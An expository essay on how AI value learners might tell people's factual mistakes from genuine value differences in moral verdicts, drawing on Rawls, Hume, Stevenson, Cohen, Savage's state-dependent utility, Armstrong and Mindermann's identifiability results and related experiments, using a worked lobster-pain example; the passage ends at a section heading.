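# Separating factual mistakes from genuine value differences in human moral verdicts

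## How a moral verdict combines factual beliefs with values

Whether people judge an act right, wrong or permissible usually depends on both what they care about and what they believe about the world. One person may think it fine to boil a lobster alive because they care little about animals' pain. Another may think so because they believe lobsters feel no pain, even though they care a great deal about animals' pain. If both became convinced that lobsters suffer, only the second would change their verdict.

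The difference matters for a *value learner*, here meaning an AI system that infers what people value from their verdicts, choices or ratings. Such a system often stores what it learns as a *reward function*, which assigns numerical scores to states or outcomes to represent what a person values. If the scores reflect a person's false belief as well as their values, the system can keep acting on that belief long after the person has stopped holding it.

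A *verdict* is a judgment that a particular act or policy is right, wrong or permissible, and the *judge* is whoever makes it, in or out of court. A *factual premise* is a belief about how the world is that the verdict may depend on. "Lobsters feel no pain" is a factual premise whether or not it is true, because "factual" describes what the belief is about.

### Starting from careful judges

A verdict given in anger, with money at stake, or without looking at the case is weaker evidence of a person's values. A value learner might therefore start with careful judgments by careful people. John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, described such people as "competent moral judges". They need only normal intelligence. They know the facts of the case, and what an average intelligent person can reasonably be expected to know about the world and the usual results of common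 actions. They follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to reconsider and try to allow for their own biases. They can also imagine what each of the conflicting interests means to the person who has it.

Rawls then kept only some of these judges' verdicts, which he called "considered judgments". The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the answer, must be dealing with a real conflict of interests, must have inquired carefully into the facts and must feel certain. Other competent judges must have reached the same answer in similar cases. And the judge must not have derived the answer by consciously applying an ethical principle. Rawls included that last condition because he wanted to find principles that reproduce the considered judgments case by case, and testing a principle against judgments derived from it would be circular. For the same reason, he defined competence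 by traits that help people gain knowledge, not by the opinions a judge holds. A value learner that fits a reward function to verdicts does something similar, so there is the same reason to choose its judges by how they judge rather than by their opinions.

These filters reduce factual error without removing it. What an average intelligent person can be expected to know changes over time and includes the mistakes of the period. Agreement among competent judges doesn't guard against error when they all learned the same false thing, since a shared error makes their judgments more stable. Rawls allowed for factual error in considered judgments. When such a judgment conflicts with a principle that has passed his other tests, and the judges give it up on reflection, he hoped to find that it came from "a mistaken belief as to a matter of fact" or from some narrow bias. He thought such an explanation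 desirable, though not essential.

A considered judgment, as Rawls describes it, states which interest the judge prefers, given the facts and the interests in conflict, but gives no reasons. A learner that collects only such judgments therefore has no record of what the judges believed.

### Beliefs about consequences, causes and capacities

The factual premises behind moral verdicts fall into roughly three kinds. Some concern the consequences of an act or policy, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. Rawls gives the example of the Inquisition, which justified itself by claiming that heretical teaching increased the number of the damned and so damaged other people's interest in salvation. Someone who believed this and cared about their neighbours could favour suppressing heretics without any wish to be cruel. Rawls objected that no ordinary inductive evidence supports the belief,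 which is a weaker charge than saying it is false. This creates a practical problem, because a learner has no accurate figure to replace such a belief with.

Other premises concern causation: what brought about something that has already happened, and so who is to blame for it. Courts in early modern Europe executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, many of them on charges of having caused an illness, a death or a failed harvest by magic. A villager who condemned a neighbour for killing a child with a curse might have held a principle that almost everyone still holds, that killing a child is a terrible wrong. The error lay in the belief about what killed the child. (This does not cover every accuser. Some theologians and magistrates regarded a pact with the devil as a crime in itself, and learning that the child had died of a fever would not have changed their verdict.)

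The remaining kind is *capacity beliefs*, which are beliefs about what a being can feel, want or understand. The clearest example is a recent mistake made by experts. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988) described a widespread belief among doctors that newborns might be unable to perceive pain. Early neurological studies had concluded that a newborn's reactions to painful stimuli did not involve the cortex. Others had argued that newborns could not interpret pain as adults do because they might not remember it, or that evolution would have given them a high pain threshold to get them through birth. As a result, newborns, especially premature ones, often had surgery with little or no anaesthesia. According to *The fetal pain paradox*, surgeons frequently paralysed infants without treating their pain, and clinicians disregarded visible signs of pain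 because the studies had concluded that pain was impossible.

Anand and Hickey's 1987 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined the grounds for this belief. Doctors had often noted that many of a newborn's nerves are not fully covered in myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals. But adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin, and the shorter distances in a newborn's body make up for the slower conduction. Newborn skin has at least as many pain-sensing nerve endings per unit area as adult skin. Under minimal anaesthesia, newborns' hormonal stress responses to surgery were three to five times as large as adults', though they did not last as long. Randomised trials found that strong anaesthetics reduced or abolished those responses, and the babies who received them were more stable during surgery and had fewer complications afterwards. In another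 randomised study, 90 percent of circumcised newborns showed altered behaviour for more than 22 hours, compared with 16 percent of uncircumcised ones.

Anand and Hickey wrote that, strictly speaking, their evidence concerned nociception, the nervous system's detection of and response to harmful stimuli, so it doesn't prove that newborns experience pain. But it made the old belief that they don't very hard to defend. The value at stake seems not to have changed. Surgeons already gave anaesthetics to adults, and Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* quotes the two researchers' conclusion that humane considerations should apply to newborns as they do to other patients.

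This corrected belief was not the only reason the practice changed. Dominsky and Solt (2026), in *Fetal Pain*, write that many clinicians in the 1980s justified withholding pain relief by the risks of opiates, a belief about consequences, and not by evidence that newborns felt nothing. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, considers personal stories as important as the research, above all the story of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who died after open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and whose mother, Jill Lawson, made the case public. Her account told many people about a practice they had not known of, and it may also have made some of them care more. We cannot tell from the change in practice alone how much each effect contributed.

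### Three people and a lobster

Values, unlike beliefs, are not obviously the sort of thing that can be mistaken, but they can depend on false beliefs. David Hume gave the classic account of how this happens in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot contradict the truth. It can be unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgment, as when a person hopes for or fears something that does not exist, or chooses means that will not achieve the end. He may want a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". He also stops wanting to do something he wanted only as a means once he learns that it will not work. (Later writers call such wants *instrumental goals*, which a person has because they believe that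 one thing leads to another, as opposed to *terminal goals*, which the person has for their own sake.) Even then, Hume adds, the judgment is strictly what is unreasonable, not the passion. In his view, reason has nothing to correct where there is no false judgment, even if someone prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

A small invented example makes Hume's point something one can calculate with. Three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, each consider whether it is wrong to boil lobsters alive. Let *p* be a person's credence that lobsters feel pain, that is, how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *h* be the weight the person gives to that pain if it occurs, and *b* the benefit of cooking lobsters this way, which all three put at 20. Each person judges the act wrong when the expected harm is greater than the benefit:

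*p* × *h* > *b*

Suppose also that the accurate credence, the one the best evidence supports, is 0.5. The example does not depend on what lobsters really feel.

| Judge | *p* | *h* | *p* × *h* | Verdict | *p* × *h* at the accurate credence | Verdict at the accurate credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | permissible | 50 | wrong |
| Ben | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | permissible | 5 | permissible |
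| Carla | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | wrong | 50 | wrong |

Ana and Ben give the same verdict with the same score, but for different reasons. Ana gives lobster pain as much weight as Carla does but thinks it is very unlikely to occur. Ben thinks it is as likely as Carla does but gives it a tenth of the weight. With an accurate credence, Ana would agree with Carla, but Ben would not change his verdict. A judge's *informed verdict* is the verdict they would give if accurate beliefs replaced their relevant false ones, so Ana's is "wrong" even though she says "permissible".

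The American philosopher Charles Stevenson called these two sorts of difference disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he was concerned with one person's uncertainty as well as with disputes between people. Ana and Carla disagree in belief, while Ben and Carla disagree in attitude. Ana and Ben disagree in both, but they would never find this out by comparing verdicts.

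Most real moral disputes involve disagreement in both beliefs and attitudes. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his essay *The Nature of Ethical Disagreement*, Stevenson thought attitudes predominate, partly because they determine which beliefs are relevant. The lobster example illustrates this. If someone's *h* is 20 or less, the product can never exceed 20, so whether lobsters feel pain has no bearing on their verdict. Stevenson also thought that scientific methods can usually settle a disagreement in belief, and that this may bring attitudes together too, but that people can agree completely about the facts and still have conflicting attitudes.

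The formula makes two simplifications that matter later. It treats *b* as fixed, but the benefit depends on both a factual belief (whether boiling lobsters alive improves the taste) and a value (how much better taste is worth). It also applies only if the judge weighs harms against benefits. Someone who thinks boiling lobsters is cruel, and that no benefit could excuse cruelty, still has factual premises, but a single inequality doesn't capture how that person uses them.

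### Resting on a belief and citing it

A verdict *rests on a belief* if the judge would give a different verdict without that belief, other things equal. We can check this counterfactual in the example by calculating the credence at which each judge switches verdicts, which is the benefit divided by the weight, *b*/*h*. For Ana this is 20/100, or 0.2. Her credence of 0.05 is below that and the accurate one is above it, so her verdict rests on her belief that lobsters almost certainly feel nothing. If her credence rose only to 0.15, her score would be 15 and she would still say "permissible". Carla also switches at 0.2, so her verdict rests on a belief too, though hers is accurate. Ben would switch at 20/10, or 2, but a credence cannot exceed 1. Even if he were certain that lobsters feel pain, his score would be only 10, so no change in his credence would change his verdict.

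The beliefs people cite as reasons may not be the ones their verdicts depend on. If someone asked Ben to defend himself, he might say that nobody really knows whether lobsters feel anything. He would be sincere, and the belief is accurate, but his verdict does not depend on it. Ana might answer that people have always cooked lobsters this way and never mention pain, even though her verdict depends on what she believes about it. A value learner that took these answers at face value would predict that new evidence about lobsters would move Ben and not Ana, when the opposite is true.

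People can misreport their reasons without being dishonest. Hume argued that calm desires, such as kindness to children, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. If he is right, someone who judges a case without strong emotion may mistake one of their own values for a fact about it.

The definition needs some care when a judge holds several beliefs that support the same verdict. Suppose a surgeon in 1980 believed both that newborns feel no pain and that opiates would probably kill them. If he were convinced only that newborns feel pain, he would still withhold opiates because of the danger. If he were convinced only that opiates are safe, he would still withhold them because he would see no pain to relieve. His verdict seems to rest on neither belief, since changing either one alone leaves it the same, yet changing both would reverse it. The definition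 therefore has to cover sets of beliefs as well as single ones. This also explains how Dominsky and Solt's remark about opiates can be true of clinicians who were wrong about pain as well.

### What remains when the facts agree

A *genuine value difference* is a difference between verdicts that remains when the judges hold the same accurate factual beliefs. Ben and Carla have one. But perhaps all values rest on factual beliefs, so that enough shared information would bring everyone to the same verdict. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an argument that bears on this possibility in *Facts and Principles* (2003), an article aimed mainly at Rawls's later theory of justice.

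Cohen's argument has three premises, which Bertram (2003) sets out with quotations in *Cohen on facts and principles*. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. Second, that explanation involves a more basic principle, "commitment to which would survive denial" of the fact. Third, the sequence of explanations ends. If the more basic principle depends on another fact, one can ask why that fact supports it, and before long one reaches a principle that depends on no fact. Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, retells Cohen's example of someone who holds that people ought to keep their promises because promisees can pursue their projects only if others keep their word. That fact supports the principle only for someone who also thinks that people should help others pursue their projects.

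Carla says that boiling lobsters alive is wrong because they may well feel pain. This counts against boiling them only if she also holds a principle something like "do not risk causing severe pain for a modest benefit", and she can keep that principle even if lobsters turn out to feel nothing. If two people agree on every relevant fact, reason without error and still give different verdicts, they must differ in principles of this sort or in how much weight they give them.

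Questioning can also show that *h* is not a pure value. Ben might say he gives lobster pain so little weight because whatever a lobster feels must be faint and over in a second. His 10 would then rest on a factual premise of its own, and better information might raise it. The running example assumes that nobody's *h* rests on any further belief, but with real people this has to be checked.

Ypi (2012) objected that Cohen's premises prove more than he intended. Cohen assumes that something always explains why a ground supports what it does, and that this explanation must be different from the ground itself. But principles are grounds too. If the same assumptions apply to them, each basic principle needs another one behind it, and any stopping point is arbitrary. A value learner would then have no basic set of values to find.

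Johannsen replies that a fact needs a principle beside it because no purely factual premise entails a conclusion about what people ought to do. Adding the principle completes the argument. Demanding another principle to explain why the complete argument works repeats the mistake of the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue, who insists on writing down each rule of inference as another premise and so never reaches a conclusion. One can still ask why the person accepts the basic principle, but Cohen's premises don't require that question to have an endless series of answers.

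The reply seems to work logically, but it does not show that actual people's values are so well ordered. Cohen restricted his thesis to people who clearly grasp why they hold their principles, and many people who make moral judgments do not. Bertram also notes that the argument holds little interest for moral particularists, who deny that moral judgment consists in applying principles to cases. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008) argue in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism* that Cohen describes the logical structure of principles but leaves open how anyone should justify them. That may limit what he can prove against Rawls, but it matters less for a value learner, which has to identify a person's basic principles whether or not the person could justify them.

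### Realists and anti-realists

People can separate beliefs from values in this way without taking a view on whether moral truths exist. Moral realists think that moral truths exist independently of human practices and thinking, so they regard Ben and Carla as holding incompatible moral beliefs, at least one of which is false. Non-cognitivists, such as Stevenson, think that a moral conviction is an attitude like desire or dislike, so they regard Ben and Carla as having clashing attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that both camps can accept that moral disagreements often arise from disagreements about non-moral matters, such as the consequences of an action. This point is especially useful to realists because it lets them explain away some of the disagreement that their opponents cite against realism.

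The camps disagree about how much moral disagreement would remain once factual mistakes were corrected. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, calls a disagreement deep if it would persist between people who had all the relevant information and made no mistakes, and suggests that the disagreement over whether it is wrong to eat animals that died instantly and painlessly may be one. This standard is stricter than the one for a genuine value difference, because people who share all the facts can still reason badly.

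Evidence from actual societies of moral differences that factual beliefs can't explain is thin. The philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest and reported in 1954 that they differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes. He did not think differences in factual belief could explain this. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have pointed out that white people in the American South are more tolerant of violent responses to insults than white people in the North. The psychologists who studied this difference trace it to the herding economies that many early settlers' families came from, and the three philosophers think it unreasonable to attribute it to ignorance of non-moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call their conclusion tentative, and critics reply that the people concerned may simply not have thought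 their views through.

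## Why verdicts alone do not reveal which part is belief and which is value

Ana and Ben both call boiling lobsters alive permissible. A value learner cannot tell them apart by varying the benefit of cooking lobsters this way, *b*, and asking for their verdicts again. For both of them, credence times weight is 5, so both judge the act wrong when *b* is below 5 and permissible when it is 5 or more.

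The learner can infer from these answers that each of them has a product of 5. But a credence of 0.1 with a weight of 50 would fit just as well, as would a credence of 1 with a weight of 5. The learner can only add that *h* is at least 5, since a credence cannot exceed 1. It can also infer that Carla's product is ten times Ana's, but not whether Carla cares ten times as much about the pain or thinks it ten times as likely. Asking about twenty lobsters instead of one doesn't help, because it multiplies everyone's expected harm by twenty.

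If Ana and Ben both became certain that lobsters feel pain, their verdicts would differ. Ana's expected harm would rise to 100 and she would call the act wrong, while Ben's would reach only 10, still below the benefit of 20. A learner that had stored a penalty of 5 per boiled lobster would mispredict Ana's new verdict. The product of credence and weight is *identifiable*, meaning that the learner can recover it from the data because no rival explanation fits them equally well. But the learner cannot recover the credence and the weight separately, however many verdicts of this kind it collects.

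### The same problem in decision theory

Decision theorists met this problem long before anyone tried to build a value learner, because they wanted to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring how probable a person thinks an event is by how they would bet on it. Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard form in 1954. In his framework a *state* is one way the uncertainty might turn out, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage listed axioms about preferences among acts and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility:

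the sum over all states *s* of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of the state, *f*(*s*) is the consequence of act *f* in that state, and *u* is the utility of that consequence. Savage's theorem also seemed to yield exactly one set of probabilities for each person, which would mean that people's choices reveal their beliefs.

It does so only if a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose its worth may depend on the state. Replace the person's probabilities with any others, *q*(*s*), that are above zero wherever the originals are, and multiply all utilities in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). The *q*(*s*) cancels:

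*q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u* = *p*(*s*) × *u*

Every act keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same. Choices therefore determine the product of probability and utility in each state, but not the two factors separately. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. They might give the event a probability of 1/2, as one would naturally infer, or they might give it 1/3 and value any prize twice as much if it happens.

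This ambiguity is worse than the one between Ana and Ben. Ana's benefit is 20 whether or not lobsters feel pain. A learner could redescribe her as someone with a credence of 0.5 whose enjoyment depends heavily on the answer: the meal is worth 2 to her if lobsters feel pain and 38 if they don't, and the pain itself has a weight of 10. (These figures come from multiplying Ana's utilities by 0.05/0.5 in the state where lobsters feel pain and by 0.95/0.5 in the other.)

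| | Ana | Ben | Ana redescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that lobsters feel pain | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the pain | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit if they feel pain / if they don't | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 2 / 38 |
| Harm against benefit, at own credence | 5 against 20: permissible | 5 against 20: permissible | 5 against 20: permissible |
| If certain that they feel pain | 100 against 20: wrong | 10 against 20: permissible | 10 against 2: wrong |
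| At the accurate credence of 0.5 | 50 against 20: wrong | 5 against 20: permissible | 5 against 20: permissible |

Ana and Ben would choose differently if they were certain about lobster pain, but Ana and her redescription would still agree in every choice. The informed verdicts of Ana and her redescription differ, however, because in the redescription her credence is already accurate and needs no correction.

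### What the standard theories assume

Savage's axioms exclude some ways a consequence's worth can depend on the state. One axiom requires a person who prefers one consequence to another to keep that preference in every state they regard as possible. Another requires that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. In their 1963 version of the theory, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann used lotteries with known odds as the prizes and required people to rank them the same way in every state.

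In a letter to Savage, Aumann described a case which shows that a person's bets can satisfy Savage's axioms and still misrepresent his beliefs. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers several ways Mr Smith might react to her death. If he would become more cautious with money, his bets can violate the axiom about prize sizes, so the observer could notice the problem. If he would instead enjoy everything half as much, his bets satisfy all the axioms. But if he thinks the operation is as likely to succeed as to fail, he bets as if success had a probability of 2/3, because money is worth less to him if she dies. If her death would leave him indifferent to money, Savage's method assigns her death a probability of zero.

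To get unique probabilities, both theories must also assume that an act with the same consequence in every state has the same utility in every state. Karni objects in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) that this assumption is only a convention, because the axioms don't imply it and no choice could refute it. He had already argued in *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996) that the resulting probabilities therefore need not represent what the person believes.

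Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the arbitrariness in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. In Baccelli's simplified version, a franc is worth one dollar if an event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar always has the same worth to the person infers a probability of 1/2 for the event. An observer who makes the same assumption about francs infers 1/3. Both interpretations explain all the person's choices, and nothing in the choices favours dollars over francs as the fixed standard.

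The convention that a reward is worth the same whatever the facts are seems harmless for a small bet on tomorrow's weather, since few people value ten dollars differently when it rains. It is less safe for moral verdicts. Someone who cares about lobsters usually also cares whether lobsters feel pain, so that fact is likely to affect how much other things are worth to them.

Separating beliefs from values incorrectly can do practical harm even when the result fits past choices perfectly. Grant and Karni (2005), in *Why Does It Matter That Beliefs and Valuations Be Correctly Represented?*, analyse a principal who designs a contract to influence what an agent does. If the principal relies on conventional probabilities that differ from the agent's real ones, the contract can lead the agent to act against the principal's interests. A value learner used to correct someone's beliefs faces a similar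 danger, because it has to change the beliefs and leave the values alone.

Some decision theorists have concluded that choices can reveal beliefs only when people can influence which state occurs. If Mr Smith could pay for a better surgeon, the amount he would pay for a given improvement in the odds would indicate how much his wife's survival matters to him. Baccelli argues that such influence isn't strictly necessary, because the ambiguity is less severe for people who don't maximise expected utility. People have no such influence over the facts that capacity beliefs are about. For example, nobody can pay to make it less likely that lobsters feel pain.

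### When people may also reason badly

So far we have assumed that everyone draws the right conclusions from their beliefs and values. Real people sometimes don't, and a learner that allows for these errors has even more explanations to choose from. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how many more in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person's behaviour as a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. To avoid complications about limited data, they assume that the learner knows the whole policy and can predict the person perfectly. Behind the policy are two things that the learner cannot see. One is a reward function, *R*. The other is a *planner*, *D*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad, including the effects of false beliefs. A planner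 and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces the observed policy:

*D*(*R*) = observed policy

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes them compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always returns the observed policy. Such a planner would produce Ana's verdicts whether she loved lobsters, hated them or cared only about the weather. So without some assumption about planners, even complete knowledge of her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Drawing on an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the learner does on her behalf, its loss would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

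The same paper gives a poker example. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he is playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The second explanation reverses both her belief and her aim, and the two reversals cancel, so her call fits either explanation.

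The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. A planner that ignores everything Ana values looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and found that contrived pairs do very well by this standard. They give three:

- A planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The person values nothing.
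- A planner that picks whatever has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to each thing the person actually does and 0 to everything else.
- A planner that picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The three pairs are simple because each consists of the shortest description of the person's behaviour plus a few lines of program. No compatible pair can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its reward function produces the behaviour. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.

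A reasonable account of a person must also state how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the irrelevant last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captured this would have to include the sizes of such effects, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which part of it counts as bias. This part of the argument is less secure, and the paper offers it as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human opinions about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple rule.

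Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity still cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Reversing both parts of the reasonable pair gives a person who has the opposite values and pursues them as badly as the original person pursues theirs well. The behaviour is unchanged, and reversing the signs adds almost nothing to the program's length.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character. But the results hold for languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, in short programs. Simplicity also fails to identify the reasonable pair when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

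The most worrying contrived pair in practice is the one that rewards the person for whatever they do, because a careless value learner might produce something similar. If Ana calls boiling lobsters permissible, the learner records that permitting it is good, and so mistakes her false belief for one of her values.

### How far modest assumptions go

It may still be possible to infer values. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that "some minimal assumptions about planner and reward" would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which aims are likely.

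If we assume that people usually act fairly well by their own beliefs and values, we can rule out the most extreme rival explanations, such as the Ana who always does the opposite of what she wants. But we still can't distinguish between Ana, Ben and the redescribed Ana, since all three reason perfectly. To tell them apart, a learner also needs an assumption about what people believe, or about how the worth of things changes with the facts.

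Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how much a learner can infer in practice under modest assumptions. They begin with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student wanted to be on time but was wrong about how long the work would take. A programmer could build this bias into the learner, but nobody has a complete list of human biases, so the researchers had a neural network learn the planner from behaviour.

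They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner is given what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. To apply the second of these, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner before training it on any of the person's behaviour.

The "people" were twelve simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards and penalties on some squares. Some gave too much weight to immediate rewards or looked only a few steps ahead. Others had false beliefs, overestimating or underestimating how often a move would go as intended. Half the agents also acted with random noise. The researchers scored each method by the share of the available reward a system would collect if it planned with the reward function the method inferred.

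| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is optimal apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some wants already known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the network did not start from an optimal planner, it inferred reward functions that were close to useless, yet it predicted behaviour better. On new grids it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. A developer therefore cannot check whether a value learner has found the right values just by testing how well it predicts people's next verdicts.

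The successful rows are less encouraging than they look. Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because a neural network only approximates planning. When they inferred the optimal agent's rewards with an exact planning model, they recovered 98.1 percent of the available reward, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning biases. That seems too pessimistic for noisy agents, on which the exact model often failed badly. Across all twelve agents, the exact model averaged only 71.9 percent.

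The overconfident and underconfident agents matter most here because their mistakes were factual. Learning the planner helped little or not at all with these agents. For the overconfident agent without noise, the learned planners reached 82.1 and 86.7 percent, while assuming that the agent was optimal gave 87.5 percent. The task may partly explain this. An agent that misjudges the risk of slipping usually still heads for the best square, so an observer can infer what it wants from its destination despite the false belief. Ana's false belief changes her verdict itself, and the verdict contains nothing else from which an observer could infer her values.

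### Data that break the tie

A learner can get further by collecting something besides verdicts, and the simplest addition is to ask people what they believe. If Ana says she puts the probability of lobster pain at 0.05, the learner can divide her product of 5 by 0.05 and recover her weight of 100. This assumes that she reports her credence honestly and accurately, and that it is the credence her verdict depends on. Small errors matter a great deal when the credence is low. If she says 0.01 because both numbers just mean "hardly any chance" to her, the learner will infer a weight of 500. (Some algorithms instead infer beliefs and rewards together from behaviour, by making assumptions about how people go wrong.)

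Bets on the facts give people a reason to report carefully, and they are meant to reveal the beliefs a person is ready to act on. But inferring beliefs from bets assumes that money is worth the same to the person however the fact turns out. Baccelli describes an expert who believes that a candidate will win an election but dreads that result so much that no payoff would matter to her if it happened, so her bets would be a misleading guide to her beliefs. Ben could have a milder form of this problem. If learning that lobsters feel pain would halve the pleasure he got from any winnings, he would bet as if his credence were 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the learner would put his weight at 15 when it is 10. Someone also has to settle the bet, which is easy for an election but may be impossible for lobster pain.

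The learner can also ask people to judge a case where the fact is certain, such as one where lobsters definitely feel pain. If it varies the benefit in that case, Ana switches verdicts at 100 and Ben at 10, which are their weights. Dividing the original switching point of 5 by these weights gives their credences, 0.05 and 0.5, without anyone reporting a probability. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could learn what Alice wanted at poker in much the same way, by watching her play when she knew Bob's hand, although we would still need normative assumptions to interpret her play. With verdicts, the learner assumes that people accept the stipulated fact, which they sometimes don't, and that the benefit is worth the same to them in the imagined case as in the real one.

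Without that assumption about the benefit, verdicts given under certainty don't distinguish Ana from the person in the redescription, as the table showed, but verdicts given under stipulated odds do. If both were told to suppose an even chance that lobsters feel pain, Ana would call boiling them wrong and the other person would call it permissible. Karni and Schmeidler (2016), in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, proved a general result of this kind. They added preferences between imaginary lotteries that fix the odds of states and prizes together, and gave conditions under which these preferences and ordinary choices determine a unique probability for every state in which the person cares which prize they get. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, argue that probabilities obtained this way represent a person's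 beliefs better than Anscombe and Aumann's do, even where the person's preferences appear not to depend on the state.

These preferences are hypothetical, though, because nobody can choose the odds that lobsters feel pain. Baccelli thinks any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. The learner must assume that people apply their real values to imaginary odds, and it can test this only indirectly, by comparing different kinds of data. If Ana reports a credence of 0.05 but her switching points imply 0.4, at least one of the assumptions is false for her, but the learner can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

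## Models that infer beliefs and values together

A value learner does not have to measure someone's beliefs before working out their values. It can treat both as unknown and look for the combinations that best explain what the person did. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early model of this kind. They describe a person by what the person believes about the world and how much they value each outcome, and also by how heavily they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations and how random their choices are. If θ stands for one complete description and *a* for the actions the learner has seen, Bayes' rule gives

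P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) × P(θ)

The learner starts with a probability for each description, P(θ), and raises it for the descriptions that predicted the actions well.

In one example, a man takes a long route through a small grid of streets to a vegetarian café. The noodle shop is closed. He may have been avoiding a doughnut shop he knew he couldn't resist, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. A model built on the assumption that he knew all the facts would exclude the second explanation. This model allows for both, and it also captures how inferences about his beliefs and preferences depend on each other. His walk is good evidence that he likes noodles if he was confident that the noodle shop was open, since he would otherwise have had no reason to go that way, but it is no evidence about noodles if he didn't think the shop was open.

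Evans and his co-authors also asked people to explain two such walks in their own words, without telling them what the man knew. One walk had 31 participants and the other had 40. One participant wrote that the man was heading for the noodles but "when he got there, it was closed". For both walks, the three leading kinds of explanation were the same for the participants and the model, with false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. The model's explanations therefore roughly matched people's, but the experiment could not test whether either were right about the man, because he was invented.

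Treating beliefs as unknown does not remove the ambiguity between Ana and Ben. Both descriptions give the verdict "permissible" the same probability, P(*a* | θ), so the verdict doesn't change the learner's relative confidence in them. If Ana's description starts out three times as probable as Ben's, it will still be three times as probable after a thousand such verdicts. This is better than confidently picking the wrong description, but the answer comes entirely from the starting assumptions. Evans and colleagues gave the parts of the description independent starting probabilities, which implies that people's values don't influence their beliefs.

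A plan can fail without any false belief. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze in which an agent that wants a blue gem spends its only key on a door near the gem, when it should first have collected two more keys. The agent can see the whole maze but hasn't planned far enough ahead. A learner that attributed every failure to ignorance would wrongly infer that the agent had a false belief.

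### False beliefs about what will follow

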